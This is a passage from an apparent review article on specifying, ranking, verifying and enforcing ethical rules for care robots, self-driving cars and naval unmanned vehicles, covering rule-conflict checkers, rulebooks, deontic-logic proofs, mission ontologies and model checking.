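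The shorter ban makes the rules consistent, but it has odd effects. If the fall and the alarm coincide, the robot must wait a minute before calling while the room fills with smoke. If there is no fire, a resident who has clearly refused help is protected from an unwanted call for only one minute instead of four. Lifting the ban when the alarm sounds would resolve the conflict without changing how the robot handles ordinary falls. Calinescu and colleagues describe a similar approach in the finished robot, whose safeguards let a smoke alarm take priority over the ban.

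The other tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, translates the whole set of rules into first-order logic and checks them together, so it can find a conflict among three rules even if no two of them conflict. For example, the rules might be "tell the nurse or the doctor about a refusal", "do not tell the nurse" and "do not tell the doctor". The robot can obey any two of these but not all three, so checking only pairs would miss the conflict.

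LEGOS-SLEEC also checks whether the rules allow anything people want to prevent, or prevent anything the robot must be able to do. This check finds that the original fall rule stops the robot from calling for help when a person is unconscious. The example contains only three rules, the third about mealtimes, and the two tools found one defect each. Calinescu and colleagues chose the rules to illustrate the tools, so the example doesn't indicate how often real rules go wrong, but it does show that even a short list of rules can be unsafe.

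The tools can find a conflict only if the formal version of the rules expresses it. In the translation by Troquard and colleagues, for example, the obligation to open the curtains and the obligation not to open them are separate variables, so a consistency checker will accept both unless someone adds a statement that they are incompatible. It also can't detect the clash over the care record without the ontology's axiom, or the clash over the two tablets without the robot's travel times.

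When people find a conflict in advance, they can settle it with an exception clause. The stakeholders decide which rule takes priority and the robot only has to look it up, so it is unlikely to run out of time. But it is hard to write clauses for every case, because ten true-or-false conditions can combine in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways and no committee will discuss them all.

### Ranking outcomes with a rulebook

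A more general approach is to rank the rules and let the robot work out which outcome is least bad. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, developed a way to do this at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. A rulebook is a set of rules, each measuring how badly an outcome violates it, arranged in a partial order of priority. The order is partial because it may leave some pairs of rules unranked. (Strictly, it is a preorder, which also allows two rules to share a rank.)

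A rulebook, like the ranked policy for an aircraft's emergency landing, always yields a choice, even if every outcome is catastrophic, so the acceptable region is never empty.

How violations are measured therefore matters. If a speed-limit rule scores 0 for compliance and 1 for any violation, slowing down doesn't improve the score of a car that has already broken the limit. Censi and colleagues suggest multiplying the time spent above the limit by the largest excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone still brakes.

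Let $r(x)$ be the degree to which outcome $x$ violates rule $r$, with 0 for full compliance. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if

$$\text{for every rule } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ there is a rule } r' > r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

$x$ is at least as good as $y$ if, whenever $x$ does worse than $y$ on some rule, it does better on a more important one. If $x$ is at least as good as $y$ but $y$ is not at least as good as $x$, then $x$ is strictly better.

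Suppose a parked van blocks most of a car's lane (an example adapted from Censi and colleagues, with invented numbers). The car's most important rule is not to get stuck. It should also keep a metre away from obstacles and stay in the lane. Both of these rules rank below the first, but nobody has ranked them against each other.

| Trajectory | Stuck (1 = yes) | Shortfall in clearance (m) | Distance over the lane line (m) |
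|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the van | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Cross the line to pass | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Squeezing past does worse than stopping on the clearance rule, but better on the rule against getting stuck, which matters more. Stopping does not do better on any rule more important than that one, so squeezing past is strictly better. Crossing the line is also better than stopping, for the same reason.

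The rulebook doesn't rank squeezing past against crossing the line. Squeezing past is worse on clearance, crossing the line is worse on lane keeping, and the only more important rule doesn't separate them, because neither trajectory leaves the car stuck. If somebody ranks clearance above lane keeping, the car crosses the line, and with the opposite ranking it squeezes past. Censi and colleagues got both behaviours when they tried the two rankings in the planning software for their research car, a Renault Zoe.

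They deliberately left some rules unranked so that a regulator could fix the important priorities and manufacturers could add the rest. They proved that ranking two unranked rules, or adding a new rule below all the others, never reverses a strict preference that the rulebook already had. Their production software had about 15 rules, but they estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, such as not scaring farm animals, in about a dozen groups.

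### Who fills the gaps?

Censi and colleagues argue that regulators, not engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after a public debate. One of their experiments illustrates why. They had the planner respond to two virtual vehicles that suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead and approached slowly, while the car was travelling at 9.5 metres a second and could not stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake before hitting the vehicle there. When the rulebook gave avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault priority over avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was on the wrong side of the road.

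The second ranking thus made the car accept a faster crash to avoid being at fault. Manufacturers have a financial interest in that ranking, which is a good reason not to leave the choice to them.

When two conflicting rules are unranked, the car must still choose between them, because it has to steer somewhere. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example of rules that may not be comparable. Yet the policy for the aircraft that had to make an emergency landing ranked animals above property, because the aircraft had to land somewhere. A follow-up paper, *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026), notes that one can always refine a rulebook into a complete ranking, and that the best choice under the refined ranking is also optimal under the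 original. An engineer can therefore rank two such rules in either order and still comply with the regulator's rulebook, and the public may never learn which rule the engineer put first.

*Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) leaves such ties unresolved for longer. If two measures are incomparable, a gain in one can't compensate for a loss in the other, so the method accepts every optimal trade-off between them. This avoids a hidden ranking in the specification, but may leave several acceptable plans when the car can follow only one.

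A single ranking may not suit every driving scenario either, so *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving cars, allows groups of rules to change places in the ranking from one scenario to another. This makes the rulebook more realistic, but somebody has to specify which scenario the car is in, and the car has to recognise it.

### Rulebooks in vehicle control

A moving car has to find good trajectories several times a second, which is harder than choosing among three already listed in a table.

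*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) requires a complete ranking of the rules, though rules may share a rank. The controller first looks for a trajectory that satisfies every rule. If it finds none, it relaxes the lowest-ranked rules and tries again, then moves on to combinations that include higher-ranked rules. With three ranks there are eight combinations to try, from relaxing nothing to relaxing everything. Physical limits on the car, such as its maximum acceleration, are never relaxed.

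Each small optimisation in this search usually took less than a hundredth of a second, but one trajectory requires many of them. If time ran out before the search found a workable combination, it would return no plan, so a working car would need a fallback.

Xiao and colleagues also use the controller to grade trajectories. A trajectory fails if it breaks a rule and the controller can find a better trajectory. A car could therefore fail for driving very slightly worse than the best possible driver, and they acknowledge that the failure rate might be too high. They suggest adding a "provisional pass" for such cases.

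*Lexicographic Descent* (2024) describes a way to search for plans that respect a complete ranking of priorities. The planner replans every tenth of a second and looks four seconds ahead. In one simulation, a vehicle cut in front of the planner's car and braked to join a traffic jam. The planner moved the car into a free lane and passed. An older method with the same priorities and the same number of computing steps left the car stuck behind the other vehicle, so the way a planner searches can matter as much as the ranking.

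Other engineers have given up a strict ranking for speed. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, describe a controller built mostly at Torc Robotics. It sorts nine families of rules into four tiers (safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency). Each violation incurs a penalty, and the penalties for neighbouring tiers differ by orders of magnitude, so the controller can solve one optimization problem instead of one per tier.

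The planner makes a new plan every 100 milliseconds and gives the solver 90 milliseconds. If time runs out, it takes the best solution found so far and adjusts it to fit what the vehicle can physically do. The median solving time was 28 milliseconds and the longest was 104, slightly more than the interval between plans.

Hajieghrary and colleagues tested the controller in simulation on 150 traffic scenarios recorded by Waymo, another self-driving car company. Averaged over 16 rules on safety and regulation, its compliance rate differed from that of the recorded human drivers by only 0.04 percentage points. But its compliance was 2.9 points lower than theirs on avoiding surfaces that a vehicle can't cross, and 2.3 points lower on speed limits, mostly in scenarios where the controller departed furthest from the human's path. The design enforces even collision avoidance through a penalty and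 not an absolute constraint. Hajieghrary and colleagues call the controller a prototype and don't claim that it is formally safe.

Wongpiromsarn's follow-up paper presents an algorithm that gives more information when time is short. It can stop at any point and return a policy with a proven limit on how far that policy might fall short of the best one at each level of priority. An investigator could then see how much better the car might have done with more time. The proof assumes a known limit on how quickly each risk can change as the policy changes, which may be hard to establish in real traffic. Wongpiromsarn tested the algorithm on an artificial problem with a known answer and in a simulation of merging onto a highway.

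### Is a strict order defensible?

When rules are strictly ranked, even the slightest improvement on a higher rule outweighs any loss on a lower one. Suppose the medicine robot ranks delivering doses on time above letting residents sleep, and has two routes at night.

| Route | Minutes late | Residents woken |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet corridor | 1 | 0 |
| Noisy lift | 0 | 12 |

If the rules are strictly ranked, the robot takes the lift, even if doing so saves only a second or wakes everyone in the building.

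Alternatively, the robot can add up weighted violations. If each minute of delay carries a penalty of 10 and each woken resident a penalty of 1, the quiet corridor totals 10 and the lift totals 12, so the robot takes the corridor. But enough trivial benefits can then outweigh something grave. Defenders of a strict order can reply that no amount of passenger comfort should justify hitting a pedestrian. Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge that in their controller a large enough benefit on a low tier can outweigh a violation on a high one.

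With a strict order, people also don't have to state how many woken residents are as bad as one late dose. The order is easier to audit too, because an investigator can name the one rule that determined the robot's action.

The two approaches can coincide. Suppose every violation of the high rule is at least $\delta$ and the total violation of the low rule can't exceed $M$. Weights $w_H$ and $w_L$ then reproduce the strict order whenever

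$$w_H \, \delta > w_L \, M$$

If the robot counts delays in whole minutes and the home has 40 residents, any weight above 40 for a minute's delay is large enough. But if a delay can be arbitrarily short, no finite weight is enough. The dispute is therefore sharpest when the robot would violate the higher rule only slightly.

The controller at Torc penalizes slight violations unusually lightly because it squares them. A violation of 0.1 therefore receives a hundredth of the penalty for a violation of 1, and Hajieghrary and colleagues report that compliance with the safety constraints settles just below 100%. They chose squares to make the calculation more reliable, but squaring also has an ethical effect, since small breaches of safety receive almost no penalty.

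Wongpiromsarn proposes a compromise that keeps the strict order but adds a threshold to each rule. Let $q(\pi)$ be the risk of violating a rule under policy $\pi$, and let $\gamma$ be the highest acceptable risk. The rule counts only the excess:

$$e(\pi) = \max\{q(\pi) - \gamma,\; 0\}$$

Once a policy's risk is below the threshold, reducing it further doesn't count in the policy's favour, and the robot chooses using the lower-ranked rules. With a threshold of five minutes, both routes count as punctual, so the robot takes the quiet corridor. The designer can also choose how to measure risk. A rare disaster may barely change the average, so the rule might instead use the worst case, or the average of the worst few per cent of cases.

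Thresholds don't remove the problem, however. If the quiet corridor made the robot five minutes and one second late and the lift made it exactly five minutes late, it would again wake twelve people to save a second. A threshold can also hide violations that accumulate. A robot that is five minutes late every night never breaks the rule, unless someone also measures its lateness over the month. Still, people can understand and argue about a threshold such as "five minutes is acceptable" more easily than about a ratio of weights.

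Even among equally ranked rules, a robot may have to weigh several small violations against one larger one. Xiao and colleagues compare trajectories by their largest violation within a rank, so they prefer a trajectory that breaks two rules by 0.35 each to one that breaks a single rule by 0.4. Censi and colleagues allow designers to add violations within a rank. With equal weights, the second trajectory is then preferred, because its total is 0.4 rather than 0.7. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a later version of Xiao and colleagues' method, uses lower-ranked rules to break exact ties but still compares the largest violations first.

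A strict order with sensible thresholds is easiest to defend when the two harms are so unequal that preventing any realistic number of small ones would not justify the large one, as with discomfort and a pedestrian's death. It is hard to defend for punctuality and sleep, which most people regularly trade off against each other.

### Weighing by degrees

To resolve such trade-offs in care, Assadi and Inverardi propose their fuzzy distress score, which determines whether the robot opens the curtains for an undressed user.

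The user sets some of the priorities, such as how much clothing counts as being dressed, but not the threshold for distress. Assadi and Inverardi set that at 0.6 because "high" begins to dominate "medium" at that point in their graph of distress levels. They therefore use the shape of a graph to answer the moral question of how upset somebody must be before his distress outweighs his privacy.

The method also treats only one side of the dilemma as a matter of degree. Once the robot has classified the user as undressed, it responds the same way whether he is wearing a shirt or nothing, and whether the window faces a busy street or a brick wall. The method therefore works more like a rule with an exception, whose condition is carefully measured, than a balance between two values.

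The calculation has a fixed number of terms, so the robot is unlikely to run out of time, though it may have to wait for a blood pressure reading. A similar score could help the medicine robot decide when a missed dose is harmful enough to tell the nurse, and whoever sets the curve for "harmful" would then determine how often the robot breaks confidentiality.

### Negotiating while the robot runs

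Exception clauses, rankings and thresholds all require people to settle their priorities beforehand. In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) argue that people often can't do this, because their preferences differ and change with circumstances. Their example is a drone that monitors the environment. To collect better data, it may have to disturb wildlife or film near people's homes, and what is acceptable may vary with the season and place.

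Autili and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Luciano Floridi between hard ethics, which covers what law and safety regulations require and isn't negotiable, and soft ethics, which covers the choices that remain within those limits. They want a running system to negotiate the soft choices among the people affected. Designers would specify how the system gathers and updates people's preferences, but not which preferences should take priority.

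For the medicine robot, the law on consent would be fixed, but the resident, her daughter and the nurse could negotiate which refusals the robot reports. Negotiation is attractive because a general rule written by the home would not reflect how the resident feels about each medicine. She may not mind the nurse knowing that she refused a vitamin, but may feel differently about an antidepressant.

Autili and colleagues set out a research agenda, not a working system. Most existing software for automated negotiation deals with prices or resources, but privacy and the welfare of nesting birds can't be measured in a common unit. It is also unclear how to represent people who are affected but can't take part. For instance, a resident with dementia may do badly in a negotiation with an articulate daughter.

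They also leave open how to guarantee that the parties agree, and how to do so without making the system too slow. Until the parties agree, the robot needs an interim rule, and any party it favours has a reason to stall.

### Asking a person

The robot can also hand the decision to a human. Townsend, Parnell and colleagues took up this approach in *Normative conflict resolution through human-autonomous agent interaction* (2025). Sileno and Zurek expect that a person will generally have to intervene when neither priorities nor overriding rules settle a conflict. Human intervention suits unforeseen cases because a person can consider facts that the rules leave out.

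Whoever answers then sets the priorities, so choosing whom to ask is a large part of the decision. The medicine robot can't ask the nurse whether to tell the nurse, because asking would reveal the information. It could go back to the resident, explain what missing the dose might do and ask again, or it could call someone outside the home who has a duty of confidentiality. These people may well give different answers, so a designer who programs the robot to ask one of them has already favoured a certain kind of answer.

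A person also takes time to reply. A car that replans every tenth of a second can't consult anyone about an imminent crash, but a care robot can often wait minutes or hours. It still needs a default in case nobody answers, and one reasonable basis for choosing it is whether the robot could undo a mistake. The robot can't take back a disclosure to the nurse, but it can stay silent and tell the nurse later if the delay does no harm. If the resident has refused a vitamin tablet, the robot should keep quiet until someone replies. If she has refused insulin, it may have only a short time before silence becomes the more dangerous mistake. The home should explain this limit to her before she asks the robot to keep a secret.

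## Can compliance be proved before the robot acts?

A care home that promises residents its robot will respect certain limits wants to know beforehand that it will. Tests help, but they cover only the situations somebody thought to try. A formal proof covers every situation that a mathematical model can represent, but it holds for the real robot and building only as far as the model describes them accurately.

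Consistency checks on SLEEC rules show whether a robot could obey all its rules at once. Researchers have also tried to prove more ambitious claims, such as that an ethical code leads to a good outcome, that a vehicle is equipped to stay within its orders, or that a program ranks its options as its designers intended.

### From duties to outcomes

Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, work through an example that Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello published in 2006. One hospital robot can end a patient's life support, and another can delay pain medication. The task is to determine which of four ethical codes guarantees the best outcome, in which neither happens.

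| Code | First robot | Second robot | Best outcome guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | Must end life support | No duty | No |
| Harshest | Must end life support | Must delay medication | No |
| Partly protective | No duty | Must not delay medication | No |
| Fully protective | Must not end life support | Must not delay medication | Yes |

A person can see the answer here at a glance, but a hospital with hundreds of duties would need software to find it. Few theorem provers work directly with deontic logic, so Furbach and colleagues translate the duties into description logic, the family of logics that OWL is based on.

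Description logic normally describes classes of things and the relations between them. For example, $\forall \text{hasChild}.\text{Doctor}$ is the class of people whose children are all doctors. In the translation, the things are possible worlds. A statement becomes the class of worlds in which it is true, and a relation $r$ links each world to its ideal worlds. "It is obligatory that $p$" becomes $\forall r.p$, the class of worlds for which $p$ is true in every linked ideal world.

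Take the duty not to end life support. Let $C$ stand for "the fully protective code is in force" and $t$ for "the first robot ends life support". The duty and its translation are:

$$C \rightarrow O\neg t \qquad \text{becomes} \qquad \neg C \sqcup \forall r.\neg t$$

The symbol $\sqcup$ means "or". In any given world, either the code is not in force or life support continues in all of that world's ideal worlds.

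The translation also needs the axiom $\top \sqsubseteq \exists r.\top$, which states that every world has at least one ideal world. This corresponds to standard deontic logic's axiom that duties never conflict. If one duty required ending life support and another forbade it, no ideal world could satisfy both.

To test the code, the prover looks for a counterexample. Let $d$ stand for "the second robot delays the medication" and $b$ for "the outcome is the best one". An axiom states that if neither harmful action happens, the outcome is the best one, or $\neg t \wedge \neg d \rightarrow b$. The prover then assumes that the code is in force and that some ideal world lacks the best outcome, $C \sqcap \exists r.\neg b$, and reasons as follows:

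1. In that ideal world, the first robot does not end life support, because the code forbids it.
2. The second robot does not delay the medication, because the code forbids that too.
3. By the axiom, the outcome is therefore the best one, which contradicts the assumption.

No counterexample exists, so the code passes. The partly protective code fails because the first robot could end life support without breaking any duty. The most practical use of the method is to find missing duties like this before anyone builds the robot.

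Furbach and colleagues ran the test with the theorem prover Hyper, which took about 2.6 seconds, nearly all of it translating the problem into its input format. Pellet, an ordinary OWL reasoner, took about 2.5 seconds. A developer who already uses an ontology could therefore check a small code of duties with the same software.

A code can also pass because it contradicts itself. If the hospital adopted the harshest and the fully protective codes together, the prover would find no counterexample, because contradictory duties leave no possible world where one could exist. The developer has to check that the code is consistent before trusting the result.

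### Duties that robots might not meet

The proof by Furbach and colleagues covers only ideal worlds, in which the robots meet their duties. The actual world may not be one of them, so the proof supports a weaker claim than the one they describe testing, that the best outcome "will come to pass" if the code is in force. The first robot could end life support even though the code forbids it, without contradicting any of the formulas. Someone must therefore show separately that the robots do what the code requires.

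The proof also depends on the outcome axioms being correct. If a patient's breathing is dangerously slow, delaying an opioid might be right, and the model's "best" outcome could kill her. The prover can't detect this error because $b$ is a symbol with no medical meaning in the proof.

### A mission as a graph

Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School start with the robot's plan instead of its duties. Their first underwater vehicle, Phoenix, went to sea in the 1990s with a Prolog program that reasoned through each mission. The program worked well, but Brutzman, Blais and Wu report in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (2020) that the experience convinced the team that such reasoning can't, in general, be proved correct for a given mission. The next vehicle, Aries, followed a finite set of steps, and the team could check its missions by going through every possible outcome.

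The more freely a robot can combine its rules, the harder it is to check everything it might conclude. This is a problem for anyone who wants a robot to reason from general principles while it operates.

*Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) represents a mission as a graph of goals. Each goal can end in success, failure or "constraint", which means the vehicle has recognised that continuing would break an ethical or other constraint. Each result leads to another goal or ends the mission. In one example, an underwater vehicle searches two areas, takes a sample and meets another vehicle.

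| Goal | Next step after success | Next step after failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search area A | Goal 2 | Goal 3 |
| 2. Take a sample in area A | Goal 3 | Goal 5 |
| 3. Search area B | Goal 4 | Goal 4 |
| 4. Meet the other vehicle in area C | Goal 5 | Goal 5 |
| 5. Go to the recovery point | Mission complete | Abort |

One constraint requires the vehicle to know its position accurately throughout the mission. Suppose strong currents make its estimate drift while it is searching area A:

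1. The vehicle recognises that its estimate will soon be too inaccurate, and reports a constraint.
2. The mission skips the sample and area B, and the vehicle starts towards the meeting in area C.
3. If its position is still too uncertain, it reports another constraint and heads for the recovery point.
4. If it can't do that within the constraint either, it aborts the mission.

If the search of area A had simply failed, the vehicle would have gone on to search area B. The separate "constraint" result lets a planner treat an ethical problem differently from an ordinary failure.

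In *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology*, which dates from 2017, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues use the result for ethical problems and also when a goal runs out of time or the vehicle can't tell whether it has succeeded. This is a cautious default, but each goal has only one next step for all these cases, so a vehicle that has lost its position gets the same instruction as one that is about to break a rule on keeping clear of shipping. Sending a lost vehicle to a meeting is questionable, and a commander who reads the graph might notice the problem.

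Five goals with three possible results each allow at most $3^5 = 243$ runs, and fewer in this mission because some results skip goals. A computer can easily go through them all, and a person could too, given time. The team banned loops in early versions so that every mission would end, but later versions allow loops with time limits.

### Matching the vehicle to its orders

The graph alone doesn't show whether a particular vehicle can follow it, so the team built the Mission Execution Ontology, an OWL ontology with classes for missions, goals, constraints and vehicles. Its *canExecute* relation links a vehicle to the goals it can achieve, and its *canIdentify* relation links a vehicle to each constraint that it can tell is about to be violated.

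OWL restrictions then define a valid mission. For example, a mission must start with exactly one goal, and a constraint on the whole mission applies to each of its goals. A vehicle is suitable only if it can execute every goal and identify every constraint. A vehicle that cannot detect ships should therefore fail the check for a mission that requires avoiding them.

Brutzman and colleagues run these checks in Protégé, an ontology editor, and search the missions with the query language SPARQL. They aim to give commanders orders they can understand and approve, and so take responsibility for the result, because the researchers believe only people can bear moral responsibility for what the vehicle does.

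Brutzman and colleagues conclude that the ontology can be used to validate that every vehicle complies with its constraints in every run of the mission. This conclusion depends on *canIdentify* being true whenever it matters. Developers have to describe the conditions that signal a looming violation outside the ontology, and Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge assuming that the robot can interpret its situation well enough to recognise one.

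The checks therefore establish that the mission is well formed and that, for each constraint, at least one vehicle is recorded as able to recognise trouble. A record based on trials in calm water may be wrong in a storm. The method also assumes that the people who wrote the plan have already resolved any conflicts between ethical priorities.

### Goals that nobody entered

OWL is an awkward language for checking orders. Brutzman and colleagues found that restrictions meant to limit what a mission could contain sometimes made the reasoner add things to it.

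The first cause is the open-world assumption. If a planner forgets to enter a starting goal, the reasoner infers that the mission has an unnamed one instead of reporting an error, just as it would infer an unrecorded recipient for a patient's consent.

OWL also lacks a unique-names assumption, so two names may refer to the same thing. Suppose the planner mistakenly enters both "search area A" and "search area B" as starting goals. The mission is allowed only one starting goal, so the reasoner infers that the two are the same. It then treats a vehicle that can search area A as able to search area B. This convention suits the web, where two sites often use different names for one person, but it can hide errors in a mission plan. The reasoner will report the mistake as a contradiction if an engineer has remembered to declare that the two goals are different.

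The most worrying possibility is that the reasoner infers capabilities a vehicle doesn't have. It is easy to write in OWL that if a vehicle can perform a mission, then it can identify all the mission's constraints. If a planner then states that a vehicle can perform the mission, the reasoner will use this axiom to infer any of these abilities that are missing from the vehicle's record. A vehicle that can't detect ships would therefore pass a check meant to catch that problem.

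For these reasons, Brutzman and colleagues began exploring SHACL, the data-checking language that Borboni and colleagues use to find missing consent forms. A SHACL check works on the data as entered. It can report that a mission has no starting goal, and it counts two differently named goals as two. It would also report that the vehicle has no recorded ability to detect ships. But if the record wrongly lists this ability, SHACL will accept it, just as OWL does.

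### Checking the program that chooses

A proof about a mission's graph does not show that the robot's software makes the right choice at each moment. Model checking addresses this by exploring every possible execution of a system to test whether a stated property always holds. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) applied it to a consequence engine, the component that simulates a robot's options and ranks their outcomes.

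Dennis and colleagues rewrote the engine in a small language that runs on Java, so that a model checker called AJPF could check the program itself rather than a simplified description that might not match it. The program's surroundings also had to be finite, so they replaced the physical arena of the original experiments, which had endless possible positions, with a grid of 25 squares.

The grid has a hole in the middle. The robot and two simulated humans start in a column along one side, and the robot tries to reach a goal square. At each step, the robot can move to any square in a straight line, while each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

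| Property or question | Result |
|---|---|
| The robot always reaches its goal | Proved |
| The humans never fall into the hole | Could not be proved, because some do |
| A human never falls once the robot believes that she is in danger and that it has a safe path to her | Proved for each human |
| How likely is the first human to fall? | Probability 0 |
| How likely is the second human to fall? | Probability about 0.72 |

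The third row is the ethical property. With $B$ for "the robot believes that" and $\Box$ for "it is always the case that", one can write it as:

$$\Box\big(B(\text{danger}) \wedge B(\text{safe path}) \rightarrow \Box\neg B(\text{fallen})\big)$$

The robot satisfies this property in every run, yet the second human falls in about 72% of them because of the robot's first move. Neither human has moved at the start, so the robot doesn't yet recognise any danger and goes to the far corner, the closest it can safely get to its goal. This often leaves the hole between the robot and the second human, so the robot has no safe path to her and the property doesn't require a rescue.

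A property of the form "if the robot can help, it will" doesn't rule out the robot moving somewhere it can't help. Dennis and colleagues trace this to the engine, which simulates one action at a time and so can't detect that a move will leave it with only bad options. A care robot with the same weakness could take the lift just as a resident sets off towards the stairs, and its log would then correctly show that it had no way to reach her.

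The proof for both humans also depends partly on the layout. If both were in danger at once and the robot had a safe path to each, it would have to choose one, and the property could fail for the other. On this grid, whenever both were in danger at once, the hole blocked the path to the second human. The 72% figure isn't a forecast for physical robots, because a robot that crosses the arena in one step is very unlike an e-puck.

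### The engine without the grid

Dennis and colleagues tested the engine by itself so that the result wouldn't depend on the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four predicted outcomes: the human falls into the hole, the robot falls into the hole, the human is in a collision, or the robot is in a collision. AJPF explored all $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ combinations.

They proved that the engine selects an action it predicts will put the human in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. They also proved that it selects an action that puts the robot in the hole only if every alternative would also put the robot in the hole, put the human in the hole, or cause her to collide with something. The engine therefore follows its designers' priorities whatever the predictions are.

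This result is the most useful for a developer who wants to reuse the engine, because it holds in any building. It assumes that the predictions are supplied correctly and that the list of actions includes a good one, and it takes the designers' priorities as given.

Dennis and colleagues mention an earlier proof that an agent for autonomous vehicles never executes a plan it knows is unethical unless it has no ethical plan, in which case it chooses the least unethical one. "Knows", like "believes" in the grid proof, refers to information in the program's memory. If a care robot misidentifies a resident as a coat stand, its memory will not record that she is in danger, and the theorem will still hold even if she falls down the stairs.

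### When the robot misreads the scene

A scenario by naval researchers Brutzman and colleagues illustrates this problem. An enemy makes a hospital ship appear to emit a warship's electronic signals. An unmanned system protecting the fleet detects the signals and immediately attacks, which the researchers classify as a war crime. A prohibition on attacking hospital ships would not have prevented the attack, because the system didn't recognise the ship as one.

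In a second version, the orders require the system to compare the signals with other evidence and to get a human's permission before using lethal force. It doesn't get permission, so it reports the threat and searches for the real enemy. A proof could establish that following these orders never leads to an attack without permission, but not that the human would recognise the trick, especially if she saw only the signals that had misled the system.

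These proofs arguably cover the easy part of the problem, since ranking four actions is simple compared with recognising a frightened person in a dim corridor. A care home might trust the robot too much because its ranking has been certified, which is a real danger if the manufacturer advertises it as "proved ethical".

But a conditional guarantee is still useful because it narrows down where a failure can arise. Such a guarantee has the form

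$$A_1 \wedge A_2 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n \rightarrow G$$

where each $A$ is an assumption and $G$ is the guaranteed behaviour. If the proof is sound and $G$ fails, at least one assumption was false. Suppose engineers have proved that a care robot will block a resident's path to the stairs if it notices her, predicts her path correctly, has a safe route and moves as commanded. If she falls anyway, an investigator can concentrate on those four conditions. Without the proof, she would also have to suspect the software that ranks the actions, and replaying a few incidents could not clear it.

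The same structure helps before an accident. If testers measure how often each assumption fails, they can calculate a minimum for the whole system:

$$P(G) \geq 1 - \sum_i P(\neg A_i)$$

Suppose the robot fails to notice the resident 6% of the time, and each of the other three conditions fails 1% of the time. The robot then behaves as guaranteed in at least 91% of cases, even if the failures are correlated. That is a poor rate for a robot near a stairwell, but engineers can see from the breakdown that perception needs the most work.

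*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report from a workshop organised by Marie Farrell, Matt Luckcuck and others, recommends a similar approach. Engineers specify what each component assumes and guarantees, then verify the component with whichever method suits it best. The workshop's participants say the weak point is that existing specification languages don't capture what it means for a perception system to be correct. They suggest that engineers might settle for a claim that the system works with some probability, at least on data similar to its training data.

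Such a probability can go out of date. The participants warn that a change in a system's surroundings can invalidate earlier verification. For example, if the care home hangs a large mirror at the end of the corridor, the robot may start to miss people it used to notice. The proof about its choice of action would still be valid, but the 6% figure and the minimum calculated from it might no longer be accurate.

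The false assumption may also be one that nobody wrote down. The grid proof, for instance, assumes that the hole doesn't move. In a care home, the equivalent hazard could be a wet floor or a trolley left by the stairs, and the investigator would have to look beyond the engineers' list to find it.

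## Does enforcing the rules during operation work, and what does it cost?

Engineers who can't prove everything in advance can also use run-time enforcement, which monitors a system while it operates and changes its behaviour so that it follows its rules. De Sanctis and colleagues built one such enforcement system, SLEEC@run.time, for the rehabilitation robot whose rule S2 can send an injured patient on to her next exercise. They measured whether it selects the obligation that the rules require and how long it takes.

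### The robot and its nine rules

Each diabetes patient wears a smartwatch that sends heart rate, activity and glucose trends only to the robot. The robot shows patients exercises on a tablet, counts their repetitions with a camera, talks to them and can call staff.

| Rule | When it applies | Usual response | Exceptions, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Start of training | Greet a patient who is ready and start the session | She cares about privacy: also close the door. The room is too warm: ask permission to keep the door open. Permission was not asked: do nothing |
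| S1a | Start of training | If she agrees to an open door, greet her and start | None |
| S1b | Start of training | If the room is too warm and she doesn't agree, alert the nurse and close the door | None |
| S2 | Training | If she isn't exercising, show the next exercise after a minute | Three, which range from encouraging her to alerting the nurse |
| S2a | Training | Encourage a patient who complains of tiredness while exercising | She prefers silence: do nothing |
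| S3 | Any time | Share her data with a person who asks | No consent, or an unauthorised person: refuse and explain |
| S4 | Any time | If she asks for food outside mealtimes, explain why she can't eat yet | Low glucose: give an approved snack and inform the nurse |
| S5 | Mealtime | Remind a patient who isn't ready to eat | Asleep: wake her gently within five minutes, otherwise alert the nurse. In REM sleep: let her sleep and inform the nurse. At risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar): alert the nurse |
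| S6 | Mealtime | Deliver the meal when she is ready | She wants something outside her diet: explain the diet and deliver the meal. Her training results allow it, or she is very distressed: deliver a different approved food |

### From a sensor reading to a task

Suppose a patient asks for food at four in the afternoon and her glucose is low. The software would handle this as follows:

1. A component called the Monitor collects her words, the time and the reading from her watch through the robot's existing sensors.
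2. It converts them into the conditions that the rules use: she has asked for food, it is not mealtime, and her glucose is low.
3. Because a condition has changed, a second component, the Enforcer, asks a server to evaluate the rules.
4. The server runs all the rules in one step. The trigger and the exception in S4 are both true, so it returns two obligations, to give her an approved snack and to inform the nurse.
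5. A third component, the Executor, converts the obligations into tasks.
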